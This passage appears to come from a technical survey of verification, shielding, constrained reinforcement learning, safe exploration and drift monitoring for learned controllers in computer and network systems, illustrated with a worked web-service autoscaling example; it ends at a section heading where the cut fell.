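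Yang and colleagues require that the congestion window not grow after a run of long queueing delays and not shrink after a run of short ones. A separate robustness property requires that the window change by at most 1% when the measured delay is off by 5%. At each training step, interval bounds give a range for the controller's output. The reward includes the share of this range that satisfies the property, so getting closer to satisfying it raises the reward, which would not happen with a yes-or-no check. For example, if the range for the change in the window is −3 to 1 and the change must not be positive, the share is 0.75.

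The verifier's share has a weight of 0.25 in the reward, so it is a preference, like the SLO terms discussed earlier, and training may end without a proof. On simulated and recorded network conditions, the new controller had a full certificate for the long-delay rule in 50 to 66% of steps and for the short-delay rule in 62 to 71%. These shares were 1.8 to 6.5 times Orca's. For robustness, the share was 44 to 70%, compared with less than 5% for Orca. A step without a certificate may still obey the rule, because the bounds are over-approximations. But if a third of the web service's decisions had no certificate, that would be 2,880 decisions a month.

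Each certificate covers an interval of values only for the queueing delays. All other inputs are fixed at the values measured at that step, so a different packet-loss rate would require a new certificate.

Performance mostly improved. On links with large buffers, the controller's 95th-percentile delay was 29 to 78% shorter than Orca's, but on the most variable of these links it used 7.5% less of the available bandwidth. Raising the weight to 0.75 shortened delays by a further 42% and lowered bandwidth use by 10.1%. Training was almost five times slower, at 6.2 rounds a second instead of 29.6. Yang and colleagues also found that training Orca in the usual way raised its reward but lowered its score on the delay rules.

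### Properties over whole ranges of inputs

In *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026) study *symbolic* properties, which cover whole ranges of inputs, whereas many earlier checks covered only small changes around one fixed input. They run two copies of a network on slightly different inputs and compare the actions. *Monotonicity* means that an action moves in the expected direction when an input changes. For example, higher measured throughput does not lead to lower video quality. *Robustness* means that a small change in the inputs never causes a large change in the action.

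For Pensieve, which has six quality levels, a drop of three or more levels counts as a violation. Only six pairs of actions involve such a drop, so the verifier runs six queries, each with a ten-minute limit. The proved property allows drops of one or two levels.

The verifier settled most questions when each input was limited to the middle 60 or 80% of its range, but left many more open over the full range. A network with 27,142 parameters left about 45% fewer questions open than one with 103,174 and earned nearly the same reward. Using several solvers also helped, since about 60% of the answers on the larger network came from one solver after the other had timed out. A few violations remained at the end of training, and some properties proved at an earlier stage no longer held.

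The results for Aurora depended on the input range. For a network with nine inputs and layers of 128 neurons, all three properties held when each input stayed within the middle 70% of its range. That region is only about 4% (0.7⁹) of the full input space. Over the full range, one solver found violations of all three properties, and the other two ran out of time.

The third controller, CMARS, most resembles the web service. It divides a mobile network's radio capacity among groups of users so that each group's SLA is met with as little capacity as possible. Its neural networks have 19 inputs and two or three layers of 32 neurons. One solver settled every question for the two-layer networks but left some open for the three-layer ones.

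In one counterexample, a change of 0.001 in inputs scaled from 0 to 1 raised the allocation from 3 units to 29, out of about 30. Traffic was light, so the main harm would be wasted capacity. In another, with the queues half full and a recent SLA violation, a small change in the inputs cut the allocation from 9 units to 1. This would be much more dangerous for the SLA, but the robustness property does not distinguish between the two jumps. Zangooei and colleagues suggest retraining on such cases.

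### Following the controller over many steps

*Reachability analysis* can prove properties of a sequence of decisions. The verifier starts with a set of possible states and uses the controller and a model of the system to compute the set of states that can follow, one step at a time. Suppose a simplified web service has a controller that sets the number of servers every minute, and new servers start immediately. The controller runs 11 servers when at most 10,000 requests are waiting, and 15 otherwise. Each server handles 100 requests a second, and between 1,000 and 1,200 requests arrive each second.

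1. At the start, between 0 and 10,000 requests are waiting. With 11 servers, the backlog can grow by up to 100 a second, so after a minute it lies between 0 and 16,000.
2. If it is above 10,000, the service now runs 15 servers. They remove at least 300 requests a second, or 18,000 in the minute, which clears the backlog.
3. If it is 10,000 or less, step 1 applies again, so the backlog still cannot exceed 16,000.

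The set of reachable states has stopped growing, which proves that the backlog will never exceed 16,000 as long as traffic stays within the assumed range. If the requirement were 15,000, the proof would fail. Running 12 servers instead of 11 would fix the controller, because the backlog could then never grow.

In larger systems, the decision that causes a failure may come many steps before it. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for that decision with ReachECO, a method for controllers that divide the state space into cells and choose one action per cell. If a reachable set touches an unsafe state, ReachECO looks for a safe alternative action at that step. If it finds none, it goes back one step and looks for a safe sequence one step longer. A solver then combines all the repairs, because two of them may require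 different actions in the same cell. Finally, ReachECO verifies the repaired controller again from the earliest step the changes affect.

Kresse and colleagues prove that every controller ReachECO certifies is safe in the modelled system and that the procedure always ends, though it may return "unknown". It returns this result when it has gone back to the first step and still found no safe sequence, or when the necessary repairs contradict one another. The original controller may still be safe, since the over-approximated sets may contain states that the system never reaches. A repair may also exist among actions the search did not try. No refinement can eliminate "unknown" results entirely, because exact reachability is undecidable for sufficiently general systems that mix continuous and discrete behaviour.

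An experiment with a simulated car shows how much this kind of proof can add to testing. The controller steered past two obstacles in all 1,000 test runs, but by the zero-failure formula, this only bounds its failure rate at 0.3%. Verification found a possible collision at the third step. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the repaired controller passed verification. The test runs almost never visited some of these cells. Kresse and colleagues leave open whether the original controller had a rare fault there or the bounds were too loose.

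In a spacecraft docking task, ReachECO certified three controllers over more than 850 steps. Before repair, the worst of them was safe in only 75.9% of test runs. Its repair changed 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total. Repairs can also improve performance. In a task that required keeping a safe distance from the car ahead, the average reward of five controllers rose from 2,434 to 3,861 after repair.

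All these systems have few state variables and dynamics that engineers can write as equations. To use ReachECO for a cloud service, an operator would need similarly reliable limits on traffic and service times. Kresse and colleagues call scaling to more variables the most important open problem.

### Searching for the worst case instead

Without such a model, engineers can search for failures directly. Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, judged verification impractical for Sage, a learned congestion controller with 69 inputs. A proof about its throughput would require a model of the network, the Linux software that sends the data, and the changing link over hundreds of round trips.

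The REGUARD system looks for conditions with high *regret*, where the controller does much worse than the best of several hand-written algorithms. This excludes cases in which every algorithm fails, such as a complete outage. REGUARD found conditions in which Sage, Pensieve and a load balancer called Park lost 43 to 64% of the achievable performance. Park, for example, sent 97.3% of small jobs to slow servers while fast ones were idle.

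REGUARD then compares the controller's decisions with those of the better algorithm and derives simple rules from the differences. One rule detects when a small job arrives while a slow server has a backlog and a fast one has room, and another makes the fast server available. The first set of rules removed 79 to 85% of the gap. After three rounds of searching and adding rules, the largest average gap REGUARD could find for Sage fell from 63.8% to 3.8%. The rules also slightly improved performance in normal conditions, whereas retraining on the difficult cases often made it worse.

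Unlike a shield, these rules come without a proof that they prevent every bad case. Hè and colleagues do prove a theorem about the search, which says in simplified form:

worst possible gap ≤ gap found + ε + δ

Here ε measures how far the search fell short of the best possible search, and δ measures how far the hand-written algorithms fall short of the best possible controller. If both were known, the theorem would bound the worst case. But the search uses reinforcement learning, and the theorem gives no value for ε. So a gap of at least 3.8% remains, and a better search could find a larger one. Even a small gap would not guarantee that the controller meets the SLO, since the hand-written algorithms may all miss it too.

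### Who writes the properties

In most of this work, experts write the properties by hand. Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* that this is laborious and error-prone, and that the resulting properties tend to cover only extreme cases. A video player with an empty buffer and a slow connection clearly shouldn't request the highest quality, but it is much less obvious which choice is wrong in ordinary conditions.

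Chaudhary and colleagues generate properties from the older algorithms that a network replaces. Their tool collects the algorithms' recorded decisions, groups similar inputs into boxes, and permits in each box any action that one of the algorithms took there. Suppose that at loads of 1,100 to 1,200 requests a second, one scaling rule for the web service chose 12 or 13 servers and another chose 13 or 14. The property would then require the network to choose 12 to 14 servers at those loads. Chaudhary and colleagues intend such properties as guidance, because a network that always imitated the old algorithms could not improve on them. The properties can also reproduce the old algorithms' mistakes. If neither scaling rule accounts for the two-minute start-up time, 12 servers may be too few.

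Most of these properties do not guarantee that a controller meets its SLO. Zangooei and colleagues point out that a network with a constant output satisfies both monotonicity and robustness. A controller that always runs four servers would therefore pass both checks even if it constantly missed its latency target.

For the web service, a more useful property to verify would be the shield's rule from the previous section, which requires enough servers for the current load plus 300 requests a second, up to the maximum of 20. The engineer can divide the load into bands and verify one condition for each. For example, when the load is between 1,100 and 1,200 requests a second, the network must choose at least 15 servers, whatever its other inputs are. Seventeen such conditions cover every load up to 2,000 requests a second. If they all hold, the policy guarantees as much capacity as the shield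 did, under the same assumptions about traffic.

If the verifier proves only some of the conditions, the operator can keep the shield for the remaining bands. Kresse and colleagues mention earlier work by Corsi and others that combines the two methods, using verification before deployment to find the regions that still need an active shield.

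## Keeping to constraints while the controller is still learning

A proof about a trained network holds for one set of weights, and every round of learning changes them. Many safe reinforcement learning methods guarantee only that the final policy will meet its requirement. That is enough when training happens in a simulator, where violations harm nobody. On the live web service, a violation in the first week of learning uses up as much of the budget as one in the last, so every policy the controller tries has to be safe.

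Operators still have a reason to let controllers learn in production. Liu, Choi and Han (2021) point out in *OnSlicing* that policies trained in a simulator perform worse when the simulator differs from the real system.

### Each update needs a new proof

An operator can verify every new policy before it takes over and keep the old one running in the meantime. The time verification takes limits how fast the controller can learn. One of the proofs about the congestion controller Aurora took about four and a half hours, long enough for the web service to make 54 decisions. The operator could release one verified policy each night, but the controller would learn nothing from a change in traffic until the next release.

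Repeated checks also require more evidence, just as testing many versions does. Showing with 95% confidence that a single policy complies in at least 99% of months takes 299 simulated months without a violation. For 95% confidence in 30 nightly releases together, Boole's inequality raises this to 637 months for each release.

A sequence of verified policies can also break a limit that each policy meets on its own. Suppose every new policy causes 43 violated minutes on its first day, while it rearranges the servers, and none afterwards. Each policy would pass a check over a month, but replacing the policy every night would cause 1,290 violated minutes in a 30-day month. The operator therefore has to verify each new policy from the service's current state, against the number of violated minutes still allowed that month.

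### A limit on expected cost

Most research on learning under constraints uses the *constrained Markov decision process*. It adds a cost function and a limit d to an ordinary MDP. If J(π) is the expected total reward of policy π and J_C(π) its expected total cost, the task is to

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

For the web service, the reward could be the negative of the number of servers, the cost could be the number of violated minutes, and d could be 43.2 minutes a month. If the operator knows all the transition probabilities, linear programming finds the best policy exactly. *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) puts the practical limit of this method at between 10,000 and 100,000 states. The earlier model of the web service has 9,000 states, so it is just small enough.

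Many learning algorithms discount future costs in the same way as rewards, which changes the meaning of the limit. With a discount factor of 0.99 per decision, a violation one day from now counts for only 5.5% of its length, so a limit on discounted cost covers roughly the next eight hours rather than the month.

### The Lagrangian method

The *Lagrangian* or *primal-dual* method turns the constraint into a penalty whose weight λ changes during training. The learner maximises

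J(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d)

and after each round adjusts the weight:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_C(π) − d))

Here η sets the size of the adjustment. The weight rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below.

The three policies from the earlier discussion of penalties show what can go wrong. They use 4, 8 and 9 servers and cause 100, 40 and 0 violated minutes a month. Suppose η is 0.001 and the controller updates its policy once a month. The 4-server policy scores best when λ is below 0.05, and the 9-server policy scores best when λ is above 0.05.

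| Month | λ | Servers | Violated minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.057 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.014 | 4 | 100 |
| 4 | 0.070 | 9 | 0 |

The controller keeps switching between these two policies and never uses the 8-server policy. In the long run it averages only 6.8 servers and 43.2 violated minutes a month, as required, but it breaks the SLA in 43% of months.

Before *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024), all regret bounds for primal-dual methods allowed a violation in one round to cancel out against a round below the limit. Müller and colleagues call this *error cancellation*. Those bounds guaranteed safety only for the final mixture of policies, not for the learning process. Müller and colleagues prove the first bound without cancellation, for a modified algorithm. Under this bound, the total excess over the limit grows more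 slowly than the number of rounds, so the average excess shrinks towards zero, although early rounds may still exceed the limit.

Violations during training are also common in experiments. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a circle without leaving a safe area. With the Lagrangian method, the robot roughly kept to the limit until it learned to run, after about 350 rounds. Its violations then increased faster than the method could raise the penalty weight. For a simpler robot, starting with a very high weight prevented violations but could greatly reduce the reward.

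### Constrained policy optimisation

Achiam and colleagues proposed *constrained policy optimisation* (CPO) to keep every policy close to the limit during training. Each update has three steps:

1. Run the current policy and collect data.
2. Use the data to estimate how a slightly different policy would change the reward and the cost.
3. Choose the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost is at most d and whose average distance from the current policy is at most δ.

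The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of the actions differ. Limiting it matters because the data come from the old policy and say little about a very different one. For the new policy, Achiam and colleagues prove that

J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest expected change in cost, over all states, from letting the new policy choose one action and then returning to the old policy.

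The bound is very loose when γ is close to 1. For the web service, 43.2 minutes a month is 0.005 minutes per decision, which gives a discounted limit of d = 0.5 when γ = 0.99. With δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1 minutes, the second term is 140, so the theorem guarantees only that the discounted cost is at most 140.5. A service that violated its objective all the time would have a discounted cost of 500.

Achiam and colleagues also describe a stricter update that keeps every policy within the limit if the first one is, but they don't use it because its steps would be too small in practice. CPO approximates this update. Its implementation for neural networks then approximates CPO, using linear approximations of the reward and cost and estimating all quantities from a sample of runs. An update can therefore break the limit even where the theory rules this out. When no permitted update would bring the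 estimated cost back within the limit, the algorithm takes one step to reduce the cost, regardless of the reward.

In the robot experiments, CPO stayed close to the constraint limit, while the Lagrangian method often overshot or undershot it. But a system that averages close to an SLA's limit can still breach the SLA in half of all months.

### From expected violations to a monthly promise

The operator can limit the probability of a breach by setting a lower d. To promise fewer than 43.2 violated minutes with 99% probability using Markov's inequality, the operator needs a mean of at most 0.432 minutes a month (the earlier figure of 0.44 counted whole minutes). That is about one five-minute violation a year, so a learner would rarely observe the cost it is supposed to limit.

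If the operator also knows how much months vary, a less strict limit is enough. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, use Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

Pr(cost ≥ μ + t) ≤ σ² / (σ² + t²)

For a probability of 1%, t must be at least 9.95σ. If the violated minutes have a standard deviation of 2, the mean may be as high as 43.2 − 19.9 = 23.3, which is 54 times the limit from Markov's inequality. If the standard deviation is above 4.3, no mean is low enough, and the operator has to use Markov's inequality or more information about the distribution.

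Giving each run a cost of 1 if it breaks the limit and 0 otherwise makes the expected cost equal to the probability of a breach, but that probability is hard to estimate because breaches are rare. If 1% of months break the SLA and each update uses 100 simulated months, the estimate jumps between 0, 1% and 2% by chance. The mean and standard deviation are easier to estimate because minor violations also contribute to them.

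Tangri and Calliess tested their algorithm, Canary, on three simulated tasks with a permitted violation probability of 2%. In 82 of 90 training runs, the violation probability, averaged over the second half of training, was within this limit. CPO with the all-or-nothing cost met the limit in 2 of 90. These figures leave out the first half of training, when an untrained policy is likely to do worst. Canary's caution lowered its reward. On one task it scored 81, compared with 203 for CPO, whose violation probability was 3%.

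Canary's theorem extends the CPO bound and, like that bound, does not account for estimation errors and becomes loose as the discount factor γ approaches 1. Tangri and Calliess acknowledge that no Canary update is certain to satisfy the probability limit. They also warn against assuming a normal distribution, which would have underestimated the violation probability by a factor of up to two million.

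### Exploring where every plausible model predicts safety

*Safe exploration* aims to avoid violations from the first action. The learner starts from a policy that the operator knows to be safe and keeps a set of models consistent with the data so far. It tries something new only if every model in the set predicts it will be safe. New data rule out some models, which makes more actions available.

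Suppose the web service receives a steady 1,000 requests a second, and 13 servers answer them within 120 milliseconds. The operator assumes that removing one server adds at most 30 milliseconds. The plausible models are then all latency curves that pass through the measured point and rise by at most 30 milliseconds for each server removed.

1. Eleven servers take at most 180 milliseconds under every plausible model, so the learner may try them. Ten could take 210, which is over the target of 200.
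2. With 11 servers, the measured latency is 130 milliseconds.
3. Nine servers now take at most 190 milliseconds under every remaining model, so the learner may try nine.

The last step would be a mistake if each server handled only 100 requests a second, as in the running example. Nine servers would fall behind by 100 requests every second, and after a minute a new request would wait almost seven seconds. The method followed its rules, but the assumption of at most 30 milliseconds per server was false.

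Research in this area commonly assumes *Lipschitz continuity*, meaning a known limit on how sharply a response can change. Kim, Pervaiz and colleagues (2022), in *SCOPE*, argue that this assumption does not hold in computer systems, where power use, for example, can change dramatically from one second to the next. Without some such assumption, though, a controller could infer nothing about running nine servers from measurements taken with 11.

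#### Sampled models

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, from May 2026, describes the unknown system with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that fits functions to data and estimates the uncertainty of the fit. The algorithm draws a finite number of possible models from this process and accepts a policy only if the expected cost is below the limit by a margin in all of them. If the sample is large enough, at least one model is probably very close to the real system, and the margin covers the remaining difference. The policy must also visit situations where the Gaussian process is still uncertain. Exploration ends when no safe policy would be informative enough.

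The safety theorem assumes normally distributed noise and a known bound on how far the real system may deviate from an initial model. It also requires a starting policy that is safe in every system within that bound. With two further regularity assumptions, the algorithm stops after a finite number of episodes with a policy that is nearly optimal among those the learner can reach through a continuous series of safe policies. If a better policy lies beyond an unsafe region, the learner may never find it.

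The theorem's requirements become extreme for a service that makes many decisions. The margin is

ζ √n T² C / σ

where ζ is the largest error of the closest sampled model, n the number of state variables, T the number of decisions in an episode, C the largest cost of one decision and σ the standard deviation of the noise. Take a one-day episode of the web service with one state variable, 288 decisions and a cost of up to five minutes each. For the margin to use no more than half of a daily limit of 1.44 minutes, a sampled model would have to match the real system to within about two millionths of σ. The number of samples also grows exponentially with the number of state variables. For B = 3 and 95% confidence, the formula requires at least 269 models with one variable and 2.2 million with three. The paper reports that far fewer were enough in practice, but a smaller sample does not have the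 proved guarantee.

In simulation, the algorithm kept both a pendulum and a cart-pole system within their cost limits in every training round. A version that checked only the average model broke the limit on both tasks. A remote-controlled race car also learned to drive around an obstacle without exceeding its limit. The car's controller used a group of neural networks instead of a Gaussian process, so only the experiment supports this result.

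#### A cautious policy in reserve

Another approach lets the learner act freely until it has nearly reached its cost limit. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) describes SOOPER, an algorithm that starts with a cautious policy from a simulator or old data. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the cautious policy takes over after that action. If the sum reaches the limit, the cautious policy takes over immediately.

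For the web service, the cautious policy could run all 20 servers. Suppose the month has had 30 violated minutes so far, the proposed action may add 5, and the cautious policy may cause 6 more by the end of the month. The total of 41 is below the limit of 43.2, so the learner may act. If the action does cause 5 violated minutes, proposing it again would bring the total to 46, so the cautious policy would take over.

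Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode's expected cost stays within the limit. They also prove that the average reward lost to learning, compared with the best safe policy, falls towards zero as the number of episodes grows. The proof assumes known Lipschitz limits, normally distributed noise and a bound on the system's complexity. It also requires the cautious policy to incur no more cost than the best safe policy from every state. Running 20 servers would satisfy this condition if nothing else caused violations.

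SOOPER was the only method that stayed within the limit on all five simulated tasks, where the cautious policies came from simulators that differed from the test environment. On a real race car, it roughly doubled the cautious policy's reward without exceeding the limit. In simulation, the limit was compared with an average over 128 runs, so single runs may have exceeded it. SOOPER's guarantee also applies only to the average.

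Both algorithms also learn in episodes and return the system to a starting state after each one. This is possible with a race car but not with a web service, whose queues and traffic carry over even when its budget resets each month.

Stronger theorems exist for much simpler systems. *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Schiffer and Janson, 2025) studies a system with one state variable, one control and a linear response, such as a heated room. Its algorithm is safe with high probability throughout a single continuous run, and its cumulative performance loss grows only with the square root of the number of steps. Safety here means only that the *expected* next state stays within bounds. The result does not carry over to the web service, because latency near full capacity is far from linear.

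### Trials on computer and network systems

*Network slicing* divides a mobile network into virtual networks, each with its own SLA. In OnSlicing, Liu and colleagues let a controller learn on a real 4G and 5G testbed, with three safeguards. The controller first imitated a rule-based policy offline. During online learning, the Lagrangian method adjusted the penalty for SLA violations. The rule-based policy also took over for the rest of an episode whenever the total violation so far, plus the further violation predicted under that policy and a safety margin, reached the limit.

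Throughout online learning, OnSlicing had a violation rate of 0.06%, while a learner with a fixed penalty exceeded 30%. OnSlicing also used 61.3% less capacity than the rule-based policy. If 0.06% were the share of violated minutes on the web service, it would be 26 minutes a month, within the budget. The takeover rule resembles SOOPER's, but a neural network predicts the remaining cost, and Liu and colleagues do not prove that its margin is large enough. The trial also started from a favourable position because the rule-based policy never violated the SLA.

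Kim and colleagues ran data-processing jobs under a power limit and found that safe settings transfer poorly. Settings that caused no violations for one program caused 32 for another, and 20 for the same program on different data of the same size. Their system, SCOPE, therefore keeps measuring while a job runs and tries only settings close to the last safe one. Its violation rate was about a twelfth that of an established safe-exploration method, and it ran slightly faster. SCOPE does not need the Lipschitz assumption, but it has no proved limit on violations.

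Other autoscalers allow short violations while they adapt. The system in *Genetic Programming for Self-Adaptive Auto-Scaling of Microservices* averaged 2.6 violations per experiment on an online shop, while the standard Kubernetes autoscaler had none because it ran more capacity than necessary. The evolved policies corrected every violation in under two minutes. If each violation lasted almost two minutes, the web service could have about 21 a month without exceeding its limit.

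### Three arrangements for production

An operator who wants both a learned controller and a guarantee can arrange the learning in three ways.

| Arrangement | What the guarantee covers | What a policy update requires |
|---|---|---|
| Train offline, verify and freeze | The one policy that runs | A new proof |
| Learn online behind a fixed shield | Any policy, while the shield's assumptions hold | Nothing |
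| Learn online with safe exploration | The expected cost of each episode, under regularity assumptions | A new check against all plausible models |

Freezing the policy gives the operator the widest choice of proofs, including proofs of limits on the probability of a bad month. It also moves the most dangerous part of learning, which can be long, away from customers. According to *SAIR* (2026), two well-known reinforcement-learning autoscalers, FIRM and AWARE, need thousands of offline episodes before their policies are usable. The operator can still improve on the frozen policy by training a successor on production data and verifying it before release. But those data come only from running the frozen policy, so they contain little evidence about running fewer servers.

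If the shield is fixed, the controller can update its policy after every decision without affecting the proof. How much it can gain depends on the choices the shield leaves to it. The web service's shield requires at least 15 servers at 1,150 requests a second. As long as the shield's assumptions hold, 15 servers are enough, so the cheapest safe policy is always to run the shield's minimum. A learner that only sets the number of servers therefore has nothing to improve, but one with other choices could still learn which type of machine to rent or where to place each service.

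Safe exploration could reveal that 14 servers are enough, because it updates its knowledge of the system as well as its policy. It also has the weakest guarantee for an SLA, since its theorems bound a mean and hold only if responses are smooth and the system can be restarted repeatedly. The safer way to get the same saving for the web service is to test 14 servers on a copy that receives recorded traffic. If the results justify a less cautious model, the operator can compute a new shield from it and verify that shield before installation.

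## When the assumptions behind a guarantee stop holding

Engineers make software self-adaptive because they expect conditions to change, but most proofs about learned controllers depend on something staying the same. The proof for the web service's shield, for instance, relies on the assumption that traffic rises by at most 300 requests a second in any seven minutes. If a television advert doubles traffic in two minutes, the shield's theorem is still true but no longer applies to the service. The most common problem of this kind is *distribution shift*, a difference between the conditions in which engineers trained or tested a learner and those in which it now runs.

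### Five ways an assumption can fail

| What changes | Example for the web service | What no longer applies |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | A new customer sends thousands of requests every night | Forecasts and test records based on the old traffic |
| System behaviour | After a software update, a server handles 80 requests a second instead of 100 | The number of servers that the shield considers sufficient |
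| Sensing | The latency probe gets stuck at 120 milliseconds | Every decision and check that uses the probe |
| Requirements | A new contract lowers the latency target from 200 to 100 milliseconds | Proofs about the old target |
| Something the model leaves out | Ten servers share a power supply, which fails | Proofs that treat server failures as independent |

Machine-learning researchers classify such changes by where they occur. Gheibi and Weyns distinguish *covariate drift*, in which the inputs change but their relation to the outcome does not, from *target drift*, in which that relation changes. The nightly requests are covariate drift, and a good predictor may still be accurate if it was trained on similar loads. The software update is target drift, which makes predictions wrong even for familiar loads. In a third type, *novel class appearance*, outcomes fall into a category that did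 not exist during training.

### What a monitor can detect

A monitor can check some assumptions directly. If a guarantee depends on traffic never rising by more than 300 requests a second within seven minutes, a few lines of code can compare each new measurement with those from the last seven minutes and raise an alarm when the rise exceeds that limit. A single such rise refutes the assumption, but by then the service may already be short of servers. An alarm at a rise of 250 would leave more time to react, but would also go off when the rise stops at 260 and the assumption still holds.

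Other failures do not show up in the monitor's data. A monitor that reads the stuck latency probe detects no problem, so the operator needs an independent measurement, such as test requests sent from outside. A monitor that tracks two login providers separately does not detect when they start to fail together. No measurement captures a change in the contract, so somebody has to enter it.

Detectors also miss changes that fall below their thresholds. Gheibi and Weyns check the DeltaIoT sensor network for new classes every ten cycles, or 100 minutes. Their detector reports a new class only if at least 20% of the verified outcomes lie outside the known classes, so it misses a change that affects 15% of outcomes, however severe the change is.

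### False alarms against delay

Assumptions about frequencies take longer to check, because no single observation contradicts them. Suppose the web service forecasts an upper bound that demand should exceed in only 1% of five-minute intervals. Normally the excess is small, and a spare server handles it. Then customers' behaviour changes, demand exceeds the bound more often, and each time the service is short of capacity for the full five minutes.

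The monitor raises an alarm after k failures in a row. If failures are independent and have probability p, the average number of intervals until the alarm is

(1 − pᵏ) / ((1 − p) pᵏ)

With p = 0.01, this gives the average time until a false alarm. With the new failure rate, it gives the average delay before the monitor detects the change.

| Failures in a row | Time until a false alarm | Delay if 50% of bounds fail | Violated minutes by then | Delay if 10% of bounds fail | Violated minutes by then |
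|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 hours | 10 minutes | 5 | 50 minutes | 5 |
| 2 | 35 days | 30 minutes | 15 | 9.2 hours | 55 |
| 3 | 9.6 years | 70 minutes | 35 | 3.9 days | 555 |

Raising the alarm after one failure produces about 86 false alarms a month, which operators would soon ignore. Waiting for two failures makes false alarms rare, but the milder change then breaks the SLA before the monitor detects it. The milder change does more damage than the severe one because it goes unnoticed for longer. A *cumulative-sum* test, which adds up evidence over many intervals, would detect it sooner at the same rate of false alarms, but faster detection would still mean more false alarms. Real failures also come in groups, as in KEDA's streak of 24 slow minutes, so false alarms would be more frequent than in the table.

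### Correcting the margin after every error

A controller can also adjust continuously instead of waiting for an alarm. *Adaptive conformal inference*, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, does not need the exchangeable data that standard conformal prediction requires. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, analyse a version that updates the safety margin q directly:

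q ← q + η (e − α)

Here α is the target miss rate, η is the step size, and e is 1 if the last bound failed and 0 otherwise. Suppose the web service adds a margin to its demand forecast, with α = 0.001 and η = 40 requests a second. Each miss raises the margin by 39.96 requests a second, and each success lowers it by 0.04.

If demand never exceeds the forecast by more than B, the number of misses in T intervals differs from αT by at most (B + η)/η. For B = 400, this bound is 11, so a month of 8,640 intervals has at most 19 misses. The bound holds for every such sequence of demand, even if demand reacts to the controller's decisions.

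The guarantee does not cover when the misses occur or how the next decision will turn out. Starting from a margin of zero, the service could miss 11 times in a row. At five violated minutes per miss, that is 55 minutes, more than the month's budget.

Larger steps make the bound tighter. With η = 400 and α = 0.0005, there are at most six misses a month, or 30 violated minutes. This would satisfy the SLA every month if new servers start immediately, 20 servers can always handle the forecast plus the margin, and the service meets its latency target whenever the bound holds. Larger steps are expensive, though, because one miss adds four servers' worth of margin, which takes about a week to shrink back.

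A smaller step size keeps the margin steadier but weakens the guarantee. With the settings in *SPLICE* (2026), a method for filling gaps in time series, the guarantee limits the deviation from the target miss rate to less than one percentage point only after 9,980 time steps, or almost 35 days at one step every five minutes.

Podkopaev, Xu and Lee (2024), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference by Betting*, remove the need to choose a step size, but their guarantee still requires a limit on the errors. Without one, demand could turn out slightly above the bound every time. They also point out that a useless predictor can have the right miss rate. For the web service, such a predictor could give an impossibly low bound in a randomly chosen 0.1% of intervals and the highest possible bound in all others.

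Tight control of the miss rate can make a bound worse even when conditions are stable. An ideal bound that fails with probability exactly 0.1% would have 8.64 misses a month on average, with a standard deviation of 2.9. A method that keeps every month within two misses of the average therefore has to move the margin away from its ideal value. Gui and colleagues prove that a method can do about as well on stable data as standard conformal prediction if the permitted deviation in the number of misses grows at least as fast as √T, but must do worse if the limit is stricter.

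Adapting does not always make a system safer. *Green SARC* (2026), which limits the cost and carbon emissions of AI agents, calibrated a bound on short conversations and then applied it to long ones. The bound held in 98.8% of cases instead of the intended 90%, so the system rejected work unnecessarily. Adaptive conformal inference lowered the rate to 90.0%, which saved resources by letting the bound fail more often.

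### Shields that learn about their environment

Shields can adapt too. In *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty*, Pranger, Könighofer and colleagues (2021) update a shield's abstract model from observations while the system runs, and demonstrate this on urban traffic control. Brorholt and colleagues update the shield and the policy together, but assume that the probabilities they estimate never change.

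In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), an expert writes a shield with unknown quantities and proves it safe for all values within given bounds. The running system then measures these quantities and tightens the bounds, so the shield can permit more actions.

One of their examples is a train that must stop before a fixed point. Suppose it travels at 20 metres per second, and its brakes slow it by 1 m/s² minus an unknown disturbance of at most 0.5. The guaranteed deceleration b is 0.5, so the stopping distance v²/2b is 400 metres. The train then takes 100 measurements of the disturbance, which average 0.1 and have normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. With an error probability of one in a million, the disturbance is at most

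0.1 + 4.75 × 0.2 / √100 = 0.195

The train can therefore stop within about 250 metres, and the shield can let it brake later.

Every such estimate uses part of a *safety budget*, the total probability of failure that the operator accepts. By the theorem, a whole run stays safe with probability at least 1 minus this budget. Once the budget is used up, the shield keeps its last bounds. The component that decides which measurements to combine must not have access to their values, because it could otherwise select the favourable ones.

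Shielded learners never crashed in any of the four simulated case studies. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, the adaptive shield averaged a return of 6.6, compared with 4.5 for a shield with fixed bounds. The unshielded learner reached 6.7 but averaged 987 crashes during training.

The form of the equations, the noise distribution and the safety condition stay fixed. Bounds on constant quantities can only become tighter, so if the train's brakes wear out after the measurements, the shield continues to use the old, better value. An expert can avoid this by letting the unknown quantity vary up to a known maximum rate, as Feng and colleagues do with the slope of the track. Each measurement then counts for less as the train moves further from where it was taken.

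### Repairing a specification

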